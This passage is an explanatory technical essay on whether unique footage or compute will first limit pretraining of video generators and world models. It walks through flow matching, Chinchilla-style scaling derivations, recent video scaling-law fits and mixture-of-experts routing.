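# Whether data or compute will limit the pretraining of video and world models first, and how scaling results from language models transfer

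## What pretraining a video or world model consumes

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a large neural network, in which the network learns from a large collection of recordings before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Video generators, which turn written prompts into clips, and world models, which predict how a scene will change, learn from footage. Pretraining them consumes compute and unique data. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Unique data is the distinct footage that developers can obtain, with each hour counted once. Both are finite, and it is not obvious which will limit these models first.

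Whether data or compute becomes the limit first matters for forecasting progress. A compute limit eases as companies buy chips, and forecasters can extrapolate those purchases. A data limit eases only when people film more, open closed archives or find methods that learn more from the same hours of video, and none of these follows as steady a trend. The worry about data began with text, particularly with *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The paper's revised forecast is that language models will be training on roughly all public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

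### One clip through training

In *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained video models at the French laboratory valeo.ai on footage from car cameras. One of their clips lasts about two and a half seconds and has 25 frames of 320 by 416 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes just under ten million numbers.

The generator works on a compressed version of the clip. An autoencoder, a network with one half that compresses and another that restores, produces this version. Besnier and colleagues took theirs from Wan, an open text-to-video model. According to *Wan* (2025), it compresses height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, except that the first frame gets its own time slot. The 25 frames therefore become 1 + 24/4 = 7 time slots, and the clip becomes a grid of 7 by 40 by 52 positions with 16 numbers at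 each. That is 14,560 positions and about 233,000 numbers, about 43 times fewer than in the original pixels.

Each position is a visual token, the unit in which the rest of this discussion counts footage. The count depends on the autoencoder and the patch size, so a token figure means little without both. Many generators merge neighbouring positions into patches before the main network processes them, and a two-by-two patch would reduce 14,560 tokens to 3,640. The meaning of "token" also varies between fields. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that in models that answer questions about video it usually means a continuous vector passed to a language model, while in many token-by-token video generators it means an entry in a fixed codebook.

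Next comes noise. Call the clean grid x₁, and let x₀ be a grid of the same shape full of random Gaussian numbers. The training program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, at t = 1 it is the clip, and in between it moves along a straight line. The direction of that line, x₁ − x₀, is called the velocity. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a condition c (a prompt in a text-to-video model, the first frame in the driving model) and has to predict the velocity. The loss is the squared error, averaged over clips, noise and values of t:

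L_FM = E ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here v_θ is the network with parameters θ, which the optimiser adjusts to reduce the error. To generate a new clip, the program starts from noise, follows the predicted velocity in small steps, and uses the autoencoder's decoder to turn the result into video.

This is flow matching, which *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced as a generalisation of diffusion. Older diffusion models follow curved paths, which are special cases of the same framework, and usually predict the noise itself. Ideally, the network would learn the average velocity over every clip that could have produced a given mixture, but nobody can compute that average. Lipman and colleagues proved that training on one clip at a time gives the same gradients, because the two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on θ. That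 constant keeps even a perfect model's loss above zero, because many pairs of clip and noise pass through the same mixture and the network can at best predict their average direction.

Language models learn differently. An autoregressive model factorises the probability of a sequence into a product,

p(z₁, …, z_n | c) = ∏ p(z_i | z₁, …, z_{i−1}, c)

and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Some video models work this way too, over codebook entries or blocks of the compressed grid.

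Flow matching differs from language modeling in two ways that affect scaling. In text, the token that follows a given passage is the same on every pass through the corpus, but flow matching draws fresh noise and a fresh t on each pass, so a repeated clip gives the network a somewhat different problem. Besnier and colleagues suspect that this is why repetition did so little harm in their experiments, a hypothesis taken up in the section on reuse. The losses also have different meanings. A language model's loss cannot fall below the entropy of text, its inherent unpredictability, whereas the floor of a flow-matching loss depends on the autoencoder and on how often the developers draw heavy noise. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, fitted a floor of 0.49 for their models, and Besnier and colleagues fitted one of 0.05 for theirs,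 but the gap doesn't show which data is harder to predict. Yin and colleagues call their floor the entropy of the training data, but that description suits a log-probability better than a squared error.

The driving runs also show why it helps to count unique data separately from training exposure, which includes repeats. Their training set holds about 6.3 million distinct clips, but the longest runs processed 28 million, so the network trained on each clip about four and a half times. Only exposure counts toward the compute used.

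### Three kinds of model

Not every model that learns from video can use the same footage.

Text-to-video generators have the loosest data requirements. They need clips with descriptions, but a captioning model can write the descriptions, so almost any decent footage will work. *Wan* describes training such a captioner and assembling a dataset of billions of images and videos. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes another text-to-video generator, trained with the same velocity loss.

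Action-conditioned simulators also take an agent's actions as input, such as a steering command, the motion of a robot arm or a key press in a game, and predict the frames that follow. Some receive the whole sequence of actions in advance, while interactive ones accept new controls as the prediction runs. The loss can stay the same as above, with the action as part of the condition c, but the footage must be paired with a record of the actions or a good estimate of them.

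These two categories overlap. Besnier and colleagues pretrained their models without any actions, then added the car's path in a shorter second stage. In *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a text-to-video model that was meant from the outset as a base for robotics and that routes tokens to specialised sub-networks, a design covered in a later section. They trained it on a mix of internet video and footage of manipulation, navigation and first-person activity. So a simulator may be trained mostly on video without recorded actions.

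Latent predictors predict features instead of pictures. The best-known family is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each frame into a grid of features, and the predictor forecasts the features of the next frame. In the robot model *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the predictor takes past features, the robot's joint state and its actions, and produces the next features in a single pass, with no noise. The loss is the sum of absolute differences between predicted and actual features, both for one step ahead and for longer stretches in which the model takes its own predictions as input. RoboJEPA is action-conditioned, like the simulators, but differs from them in its target.

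A robot can plan with less compute if its world model doesn't generate pixels. *LaLa-World* (2026) says that planning with a video generator takes a lot of compute because the planner has to compare many candidate action sequences, and the generator must synthesise the visual detail of every imagined future. The saving in training is easy to overstate, though. Zholus and colleagues varied the predictor from 22 million to 8 billion parameters but kept the encoder frozen, so their scaling results leave out the footage and compute used to train the encoder.

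### How model size and data grow with compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget can spend it on a bigger network or on more training examples. For language models the standard treatment is that of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and fitted the final loss with

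L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite network: even a perfectly trained one falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. A and B set the size of the two penalties, α and β how fast they shrink.

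Compute ties N and D together. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice that. Hence C ≈ 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The first penalty falls as N grows and the second rises, because a bigger model leaves money for fewer tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

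α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the best split, then, a one per cent increase in model size and a one per cent increase in data would each lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for the two quantities gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponents add up to one because the product of N and D must grow in proportion to C. When α and β are about equal, both exponents are near one half. A hundredfold increase in compute then calls for a model about ten times as large and about ten times as much data.

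Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways. Two of them put both exponents within 0.01 of one half. The third, which fitted the formula directly, gave 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points and found that the original optimiser had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which makes the exponents 0.51 and 0.49. At Chinchilla's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the corrected law gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. The actual model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The uncorrected fit gives about 70 tokens per parameter. An error of that size in the exponents and constants would make any estimate of when data runs out unreliable, and fits for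 video rest on far fewer large-scale runs.

Two assumptions in the derivation may not hold for video. The first is that compute is proportional to N times D. Attention, which lets tokens in a clip exchange information, takes more compute per token as the clip gets longer. Yin and colleagues estimate the training compute per token as ¾·N·(7 + n/d), where n is the number of tokens in the clip and d is the width of the network. For short clips in wide networks this is about 5N, close to the usual 6N. For a clip of 14,560 tokens in a network 2,048 wide, it is nearly 11N, about twice as much. The assumption is therefore reasonable while clip length and resolution stay fixed, but poor when a developer moves to longer or higher-resolution video.

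The other assumption is that no token is repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues had a corpus larger than any of their runs used, so their D measured both the amount of unique data and the amount the model trained on. A laboratory with 5,500 hours of driving video has to repeat data almost immediately, and the second amount then exceeds the first.

### When data binds

Let U be the unique data available for a given kind of model, in the same tokens as D. Repeating it helps, though each repeat is worth less than fresh footage. Let m be the number of times over that U can count, once every repeat gets credit only for what it is worth; the section on reuse gives the formula for it. Data binds when the compute-optimal exposure exceeds what the unique data can supply after useful repetition:

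D_opt(C) > m·U

Below that line the model is compute-bound, and a larger budget would help more than a larger archive. Above it the model is data-bound. Inserting the expression for D_opt gives the budget at which the switch happens:

C_switch = 6·(G·m·U)^((α+β)/α)

With the corrected text constants, the outer exponent is about 2.05, so doubling the footage raises the switching budget about fourfold, and a tenfold error in the footage estimate changes it by a factor of more than a hundred. Yin and colleagues found that the best size of a video model grows as C^0.41, so exposure grows as roughly C^0.59, and the same tenfold error changes the budget about fiftyfold. In both cases, a switching date based on a rough count of footage is very uncertain.

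*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) draws the boundaries for text somewhat differently. It holds model size fixed, calls a run data-bound once further repetition stops helping, and adds a model-bound regime in which the network is too small for more compute or data to help. The criterion here lets the model grow with the compute budget, so it treats model size as a use of compute rather than a third scarce input. It also marks a gradual change. Past the boundary, a bigger compute budget still lowers the loss, through larger models and a few more passes over the data, but by less than the scaling law for fresh data would predict.

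Commercial models will probably run out of data earlier than the criterion predicts. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller network on more data than is optimal, because a small network is cheaper to run, and so they run out of footage at a lower compute budget. Villalobos and colleagues allow for the same effect in text. The answer can also differ by domain, because general web video, driving footage and robot recordings each have their own U. Robot data may become the limit at a compute budget where web video is still far from running out.

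Several other shortages are also called data limits but should be kept separate from this one. A shortage of high-quality footage is the easiest to relieve, because a developer can relax the filter and accept worse clips. The first round of filtering for Wan removed about half of the candidate material for faults such as blur, overlaid text or a length under four seconds, and later rounds excluded shaky amateur footage and gave interviews less weight. Only the material that passes the filters belongs in U. Rights can also restrict supply, and a licence or a change in the law can enlarge U immediately, without new filming. Besnier and colleagues could not scrape more driving video from the web because it is expensive to collect and privacy law restricts its use, and their supplier had blurred the faces and licence plates in the footage they had.

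Action labels are scarce even where video is plentiful. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public robot datasets into 15,022 hours of video and 6,692 hours of recorded action. The video total is larger because it counts each camera separately and many demonstrations were filmed with two or three cameras, so the difference does not represent unlabelled video. Other datasets do lack action labels, though developers can sometimes reconstruct them. Besnier and colleagues had driving footage with no record of the car's path, so they used another network to estimate the path from the video, removed the physically implausible stretches and trained on the rest.

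## How dense scaling laws carry over from language to video

The budget at which footage would run out depends on the exponents α and β and the constant G, whose values a forecaster cannot simply copy from text. The law has the same form in image and video diffusion models as in language models, with the loss falling towards a floor as a power of model size and of training exposure, and small runs predict the loss of larger models to within a few per cent. But fitted exponents differ from one study to the next, the best learning rate and batch size follow rules of their own, and a visual model should train on several times as many tokens as a language model of the same size.

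### An early fit for video

Yin and colleagues, several of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, published an early fit for video in 2024. They used clips of 17 frames at 256 by 256 pixels and followed one of the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text. For a fixed compute budget they trained models of several sizes, giving the small ones more tokens and the large ones fewer, so that every run cost the same. Loss plotted against model size then forms a shallow U, which researchers call an IsoFLOP curve, with the best size at its lowest point. Five such curves, for budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, had minima close to the line

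N_opt = 1.58·C^0.41

They also fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to the loss itself, using models with 17 million to 260 million parameters, and tested it on larger models. A 1.07-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens had a loss within 0.03 per cent of the prediction. The loss of a 0.72-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, using nearly a hundred times the compute of the largest IsoFLOP budget, was within 0.15 per cent.

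Percentage errors like these can make a scaling law look more accurate than it is, because they are calculated on the total loss, which includes the irreducible floor. When Yin and colleagues repeated the test with single images, they predicted a loss of 0.6414 for a 1.07-billion-parameter model and measured 0.6340, an error of 1.2 per cent. Their fitted floor was 0.6183, so the predicted loss above the floor was 0.023 and the measured loss above it was 0.016. The prediction was therefore almost 50 per cent too high for the part of the loss that training can still reduce.

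### Tuning, and how far to trust an exponent

Yin and colleagues found video models more sensitive than language models to two settings. Batch size is the number of clips the optimiser averages over before it updates the network, and the learning rate sets how large each update is. A bigger batch gives a less noisy update, but for the same number of tokens it leaves fewer updates. A higher learning rate speeds up early progress and makes late updates overshoot. With T for training tokens, their fits for the best settings were

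B_opt ∝ T^0.81·N^0.19 and η_opt ∝ T^(−0.05)·N^(−0.16)

With ten times as many tokens, the batch should therefore be about 6.4 times as large. For single images, the same procedure gave a batch exponent of only 0.15 for tokens, so the batch should be 1.4 times as large for the same increase. Batch-size settings therefore do not carry over even from images to video within one laboratory.

Poor tuning also distorts the scaling law. When Yin and colleagues gave every model the same batch size and learning rate, the exponent relating the best model size to compute rose from 0.41 to 0.52, because fixed settings suit some sizes better than others and so shift the size at which loss is lowest for each compute budget. They report that at 10²² FLOP the tuned law gives a model with 39.9 per cent fewer parameters at a similar loss. Their two IsoFLOP formulas give a larger gap, with about 2.1 billion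 parameters for the tuned law and 4.0 billion for the untuned one. The 39.9 per cent figure fits better with a second tuned law, which they derived from the loss formula.

More recent studies avoid some of this tuning. Language model developers already use rules that rescale initial weights and learning rates with the width of the network, so that the best settings for a small model stay close to the best for a large one. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, Luma AI, 2026) applied such rules to text-to-image models, checking them at 60 to 250 million parameters and then using the same base learning rate up to 2 billion. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, Adobe, 2026) had to adapt the rules because its network combines several kinds of layer whose widths grow at different rates. With a separate scaling ratio for each group of weights, the best learning rate stayed near 0.001 from 20 million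 to 1.12 billion active parameters. Without the adapted rules, it drifted and some runs became unstable.

Even with careful tuning, the exponents remain uncertain. In the loss formula of Yin and colleagues, the fitted exponents are 0.2917 for tokens and 0.3188 for model size. By the Chinchilla derivation, the best model size should then grow as compute to the power 0.2917/(0.2917 + 0.3188), or about 0.48. Yin and colleagues obtained 0.43 from the same formula by searching for the minimum at each compute budget, and 0.41 from the IsoFLOP curves. The compute used by attention does not explain the gap. In their compute formula, it makes large models need slightly less compute per parameter, which would push the exponent above 0.48. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, a size exponent of 0.41 means training on 57 times as many tokens, while 0.48 means 37 times as many.

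The fitted exponent is uncertain partly because, at fixed compute, the curve of loss against model size is nearly flat around its minimum. Chickering and colleagues found that an image model trained on twice the optimal number of tokens per parameter, at the same compute, has a loss less than 0.5 per cent above the minimum. A little noise in the measured losses therefore moves the apparent minimum a long way. This barely affects a developer who picks a slightly wrong model size, but a forecaster who extrapolates the wrong exponent over several orders of magnitude can misjudge how much footage is needed by a large factor.

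### Three laws for driving footage

Besnier and colleagues tested a much wider range of model sizes on a single kind of footage. They did more than 200 runs across 11 sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. For each size, they tried several learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They trained every model from scratch, whereas Yin and colleagues started from the weights of an image generator, which may bias the scaling they measured.

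The first law holds exposure at 10 million clips and varies the model, with N in millions of parameters:

L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041·N^(−0.2125)

The second follows each model as it trains, with D in units of 10 million clips and separate constants for every size:

L(D) = L₀ + A·D^(−α_D)

Here α_D averages 0.74 and shows no trend with size. A is around 0.005 for most of the models, and the floor L₀ falls from 0.147 for the smallest to 0.078 for the largest. The third law takes the best run at each compute budget, with C in units of 10¹² FLOP:

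L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.154)

The exponents, 0.74 for exposure and 0.21 for size, measure how quickly the remaining gap in loss closes. They don't show that data matters more than size, because the gap may be small to begin with. At 10 million clips D equals 1, so the exposure term equals A, and unlimited further training would lower a model's loss by only about 0.005. Moving from 135 million to 1.1 billion parameters lowers the floor by 0.014, from 0.092 to 0.078.

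The larger model also does better at equal compute. It needs roughly eight and a half times as much compute per clip. Using that compute to train the 135-million-parameter model for longer would lower its loss by about 0.004, according to its fitted curve. At 10 million clips, the larger model's measured loss is 0.014 lower than the smaller model's. Besnier and colleagues similarly conclude that longer training is the quickest way to improve a model of fixed size, but that as the budget grows, an increasing share should go into larger models.

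A steep exposure exponent slows the growth in demand for data. In the Chinchilla formula, the best exposure grows with compute as C^(α/(α+β)), so it grows more slowly when β is larger. Since A changes fairly little with model size, the first two driving laws combine into a formula of this type, with α = 0.21 and β = 0.74. The best model size then grows as about C^0.78 and the best exposure only as C^0.22. With these values, the loss at the best split of compute should fall towards its floor as C^(−0.165), close to the exponent of −0.154 that Besnier and colleagues fitted directly.

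If exposure grew as slowly as C^0.22, driving footage would last through very large increases in compute. But the evidence for that exponent is weak because no run went beyond 28 million clips, and over so short a range, a curve with a lower floor and a shallower exponent can fit almost as well. If that curve is correct, the demand for footage would grow faster.

### The test at nine billion parameters

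The final driving model had nine billion parameters, the most that Besnier and colleagues could train on one machine with four H100 processors. For 10 million clips, the compute law predicted a loss of 0.0753 and the model-size law predicted 0.0746. After 12 million clips, the model reached 0.0781, the lowest loss in the study. The researchers put the error at 3.6 per cent, for a model eight times the size of the largest one used to fit the laws.

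The result is less impressive when compared with the improvement the law predicted. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had reached 0.0828, so the compute law implied a gain of 0.0075 from the larger model. The actual gain was 0.0047, a little over three fifths of that, and it took slightly more training. Besnier and colleagues think the learning rate is the likely cause. They had to cut it to a tenth after 3.2 million clips because training had become unstable, but made no such cut in the smaller runs used to fit the law.

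They also fitted a floor of 0.0748 to the large model's own training curve and took its closeness to 0.0753, the loss that the compute law predicted for 10 million clips, as independent confirmation. That is hard to accept, because the floor is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training. If the floor is right, even endless training would bring the model only slightly below the predicted loss.

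The lower loss also did not bring better scores on every measure of quality. The usual measures are Fréchet distances, which compare the statistics of generated and real material in the feature space of a separate network. FID does this for single frames and FVD for whole clips, and lower is better. On the team's own test footage, the 9-billion-parameter model scored better than the 1.1-billion one on both versions of FID. On FVD, it scored better with one feature network (75.9 against 89.5) and worse with the other (37.2 against 33.9). After further training with the car's path as an input, it scored better on all four measures.

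On nuScenes, a public driving benchmark, the larger model did worse on one of the two FVD scores in both test splits, with 32.6 against 30.7 and 39.8 against 38.0 (lower is better), but did better on the other measures. Besnier and colleagues suspect that the cause was the lower learning rate they used when adapting the large model to nuScenes. Choosing a model size by that FVD score alone would have favored the smaller model, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

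### Does vision need more data than text?

Several teams have compared vision and text directly, and their results conflict. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained single models on text, images and video together. They found that the optimal amount of data grows with training compute C as C^0.63 for vision and C^0.53 for text. At those rates, the optimal ratio of vision data to text data would be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion.

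Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained models on text, images and audio and found C^0.50 scaling for both text and vision. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, instead varies the shares of text, image understanding and image generation within a fixed budget. Image generation comes close to its best scores with only 5 per cent of the tokens.

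The table lists these results with the other fits. Its last column shows how much more data each exponent implies when compute grows a thousandfold. Ge et al. and Khandelwal et al. used mixture-of-experts models but kept the routing settings the same at every size, so their exponents can be compared with those for dense models.

| Study | What the model predicts | Objective | Size exponent | Data exponent | Data for 1,000 times the compute |
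|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Text | Next token | 0.47 | 0.53 | 39 times |
| Tong and colleagues | Image features | Flow matching | 0.37 | 0.63 | 78 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text | Next token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Image codebook entries | Next token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 times |
| Chickering and colleagues | Compressed images | Flow matching | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 times |
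| Ge and colleagues | Compressed images | Flow matching | 0.48–0.52 | 0.48–0.51 | 28–34 times |
| Ge and colleagues | Compressed video | Flow matching | 0.54–0.56 | 0.43–0.46 | 20–23 times |
| Yin and colleagues | Compressed video | Diffusion | 0.41 | 0.59 | 57 times |
| Besnier and colleagues, implied | Compressed driving video | Flow matching | 0.78 | 0.22 | 5 times |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | Image features | Flow matching | None fitted | None fitted | – |

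Part of the disagreement is about whether "more data" means more tokens per parameter at a given budget or a need for data that grows faster as budgets rise. The studies that allow a comparison of tokens per parameter agree fairly well. Their figures differ by more than a factor of two, but all are well above the usual 20 for text. Chickering and colleagues, whose runs reach 10²² FLOP, put the optimum for images at about 200 tokens per parameter, and every fitting procedure they tried gave a figure within about 17 of that. Yin and colleagues trained a 0.72-billion-parameter video model, close to the optimal size for its budget, on 195 tokens per parameter. The loss formulas of Ge and colleagues give an optimum of about 80 tokens per active parameter at 10²¹ FLOP, for both images and video.

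Training on higher-resolution images can require more tokens but fewer images. Chickering and colleagues trained models at four resolutions and, assuming balanced exponents, found that the optimum rises from 165 tokens per parameter at 256 by 256 pixels to 247 at 768 by 768. But each image takes up 256 tokens at the lower resolution and 2,304 at the higher, so a model with a billion parameters would need about 645 million small images or 107 million large ones. They conclude that compute, not data, limits high-resolution image training. The same may hold for longer or sharper video clips, in which case a fixed stock of footage would go further. However, Yin and colleagues did not vary resolution or frame rate, and each of the other video fits here is based on a single format.

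### What could explain the different exponents

Tong and colleagues used flow matching for images and Khandelwal and colleagues used next-token prediction, but the training objective may not explain why their results differ, because Chickering and colleagues and Ge and colleagues also used flow matching and found balanced exponents for images. On text, diffusion seems to shift the balance toward larger models rather than more data. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that, for every type of noise it tested, the best model size grows faster with compute than in published laws for autoregressive models. This finding may not apply to video, because replacing or masking words differs from adding Gaussian noise to a compressed picture, but it gives no support to the idea that diffusion by itself makes a model need more data.

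The tokenizer is harder to rule out as a reason the exponents differ. Tong et al. had their model generate the features of SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained on captioned images. Chickering et al. and Ge et al. used autoencoders that reconstruct pixels, and Khandelwal et al. used a codebook. Only Tong et al. found a strongly data-heavy exponent for images. But none of these teams refitted the exponents after changing only the tokenizer, and Khandelwal et al. warn that their coefficients probably depend on both tokenizer and objective. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports the same pattern of transfer between text and images for four image representations. This is evidence about mixing data, but it doesn't show whether the tokenizer affects the exponents.

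The best split between model size and data depends on the metric. When Chickering and colleagues optimized for FID instead of loss, data had to grow much faster than model size. When they used CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt, model size had to grow faster than data. They also tested how well the models' internal features classify photographs. The optimal number of tokens per parameter was far lower for this than for generation, though it rose with compute.

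This helps to explain the low data needs in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. In its grid of runs on a trillion tokens each, a mix of 70 per cent text, 25 per cent image understanding and 5 per cent image generation scored best on two benchmarks of how closely images follow their prompts, but a mix with 45 per cent generation had the lowest diffusion loss. The larger runs, on 2 trillion tokens, show the same pattern. Cutting generation from 25 to 5 per cent and replacing it with text raised one prompt-following score from 0.467 to 0.482, but worsened diffusion loss from 0.261 to 0.272 and FID from 5.13 to 5.23. These are small differences between single runs, but they fit the view that a model can learn much of what it needs to follow prompts from text and captioned images, while how the images look depends more on generation data.

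Five per cent of 2 trillion tokens is also a lot of data. At 256 tokens per picture, it is as many as 390 million pictures, more than the roughly 350 million in the dataset. Every run in the grid had the same budget, so the experiment cannot show how the need for data grows with compute, and therefore does not contradict Tong and colleagues' exponent.

The Meta and Oxford experiments conflict with Khandelwal and colleagues on whether text helps image generation. In the Meta and Oxford experiments, adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved image generation under all four representations. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helps a model understand images but interferes with generating them. One possible reason is that the smaller Meta and Oxford models process text and images in separate feed-forward layers, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues saw text and images sharing the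 same experts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The disagreement matters because, if text can replace some visual data, a shortage of footage would limit pretraining later.

Tuning could explain as much of the disagreement as any of these factors. Yin and colleagues changed their exponent by 0.11 just by changing how they set batch size and learning rate, and the vision exponent that Tong and colleagues found is only 0.13 from a balanced split. Sparsity is a less likely cause, since Tong and colleagues found almost the same vision exponent, 0.64 for data, with a mixture-of-experts model.

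For general video, the fits by Ge and colleagues and Yin and colleagues suggest that the best exposure grows as C to a power between 0.43 and 0.59. Tong and colleagues measured their higher figure on still images. The much lower figure for driving comes from one dataset and one clip length, so applying it to web video would be rash.

### Images and video within one study

The fits by Ge and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of images and video, because they used the same architecture, autoencoder and tuning rules for both and never repeated data within a run. Ge and colleagues estimated the exponents from the best checkpoint at each level of compute, from IsoFLOP curves, and from a direct fit of the loss formula. All three methods favoured increasing model size slightly more for video than for images. Ge and colleagues suggest that a video model needs extra capacity to track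 objects, motion and the camera from frame to frame, so additional parameters help more than additional tokens.

The direct fit for video is weak on its own because it uses the final checkpoints of 30 runs whose token counts differ by only about a factor of five. When Ge and colleagues refitted the formula on random subsets of the model sizes, 80 per cent of the size exponents fell between 0.47 and 0.80, and they claim only the direction of the shift. Even that direction is open to doubt, because images favour larger models more than video does in the experiments of Yin and colleagues. Their single-image fit has exponents of 0.4183 for tokens and 0.2935 for size, which imply that the optimal model size grows with compute as C^0.59, compared with C^0.48 for video.

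Ge and colleagues also tested mixes of one to five images per video clip, at budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Image loss was lowest at three or four images per clip, but video loss was lowest at one image per clip at every budget. That was the most video-heavy mix they tried. They limited the range partly because they had less video than images and wanted to avoid repeating it. At these small scales, still images did not fully substitute for video in reducing video loss.

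### How developers choose a size

Developers have used these laws to choose either a model's size or how long to train it. Ge and colleagues fitted their laws first, then chose a model with 2 billion active parameters out of 11 billion to suit a training budget of about 600 days on a single H100. Besnier and colleagues based their model's size on what their machine could hold and used the laws to decide how long to train. For their 9-billion-parameter model, the balance condition for the Chinchilla formula gives an optimal exposure of about 12 million clips, which is what the model received. In the larger test by Yin and colleagues, the law gave an optimum of 0.64 billion parameters, but they could only add whole layers, so they used 0.72 billion.

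Training a smaller language model on more tokens than is compute-optimal saves on running costs but clearly worsens performance. Chickering and colleagues compared their image models with a family of language models and found that this hurt the language models much more. The image models' loss barely rose up to about twice the optimal number of tokens per parameter, but it rose steeply when they were trained on too few tokens. Chickering and colleagues therefore advise developers to err on the side of a smaller model and more data. If video models behave the same way, their developers have even less reason than language model developers to keep to the compute-optimal split between model size and data.

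## How mixture-of-experts scaling carries over to video diffusion

A smaller network takes less compute to run but can represent less. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models partly avoid this trade-off by storing many more parameters than they use for any one token. Language model developers adopted this sparse design first. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in studies of text, more and smaller experts improved efficiency up to an optimum that depends on compute. It also reports that leading language models now use only 3 to 10 per cent of their parameters per token.

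Mixture-of-experts designs also improve video diffusion models, but in several experiments the gains from sparsity level off while the model still uses a larger share of its parameters than sparse language models do. At a given compute budget, a sparse video model probably also needs more training footage than a dense one.

### How a token reaches its experts

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, alternates attention layers with feed-forward networks that process each token on its own. An MoE model replaces most of the feed-forward networks with sets of smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few experts for each token. LingBot-Video, the video model that Ma and colleagues built as a base for robotics, has 128 routed experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

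The router begins by scoring every expert. A token arrives as a list of numbers, u, and each expert j has a learned list of the same length, r_j. Their affinity is

a_j = sigmoid(u · r_j)

where the sigmoid function squeezes the product into the range from 0 to 1. The router then adds a correction b_j to each score and keeps the eight experts with the highest totals. (In LingBot-Video it first narrows the choice to a few groups of experts, which limits the traffic between processors.) The correction affects only this choice. The weight of each chosen expert depends on its original score:

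g_j = γ·a_j / Σ a_k

Here the sum runs over the chosen experts, and γ is a scaling factor. The output of the layer is

m(u) = Σ S_i(u) + Σ g_j·E_j(u)

The E_j are the chosen experts. The S_i are shared experts, which process every token and can learn what all tokens have in common. Results on shared experts are mixed. *PixelMoE* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2026) improved an image generator's FID from 2.22 to 1.78 by adding a shared expert while keeping the number of active parameters the same. Liu and colleagues saw a slight gain on compressed images and a slight loss on raw pixels, and Ge and colleagues left shared experts out because the routed ones were enough.

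The correction b_j is there for load balancing. Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get more training and become even better choices. To prevent this, the training program counts how many tokens each expert received, n_j, compares the count with the average n̄, and adjusts the correction by a small step η:

b_j ← b_j − η·sign(n_j − n̄)

In a test by Ge and colleagues, the busiest expert received about 1.5 times its fair share with this rule and more than six times without it. Ma and colleagues added a penalty for imbalance within a single video, because averages over a whole batch can hide this imbalance.

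Developers find this attractive because it adds parameters without adding compute per token. Ge and colleagues used eight of 56 experts per token and made each expert one eighth as wide as the dense layer it replaced. The eight together use as much compute as the dense layer, but all 56 contain seven times as many parameters. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, N therefore stands for active parameters only.

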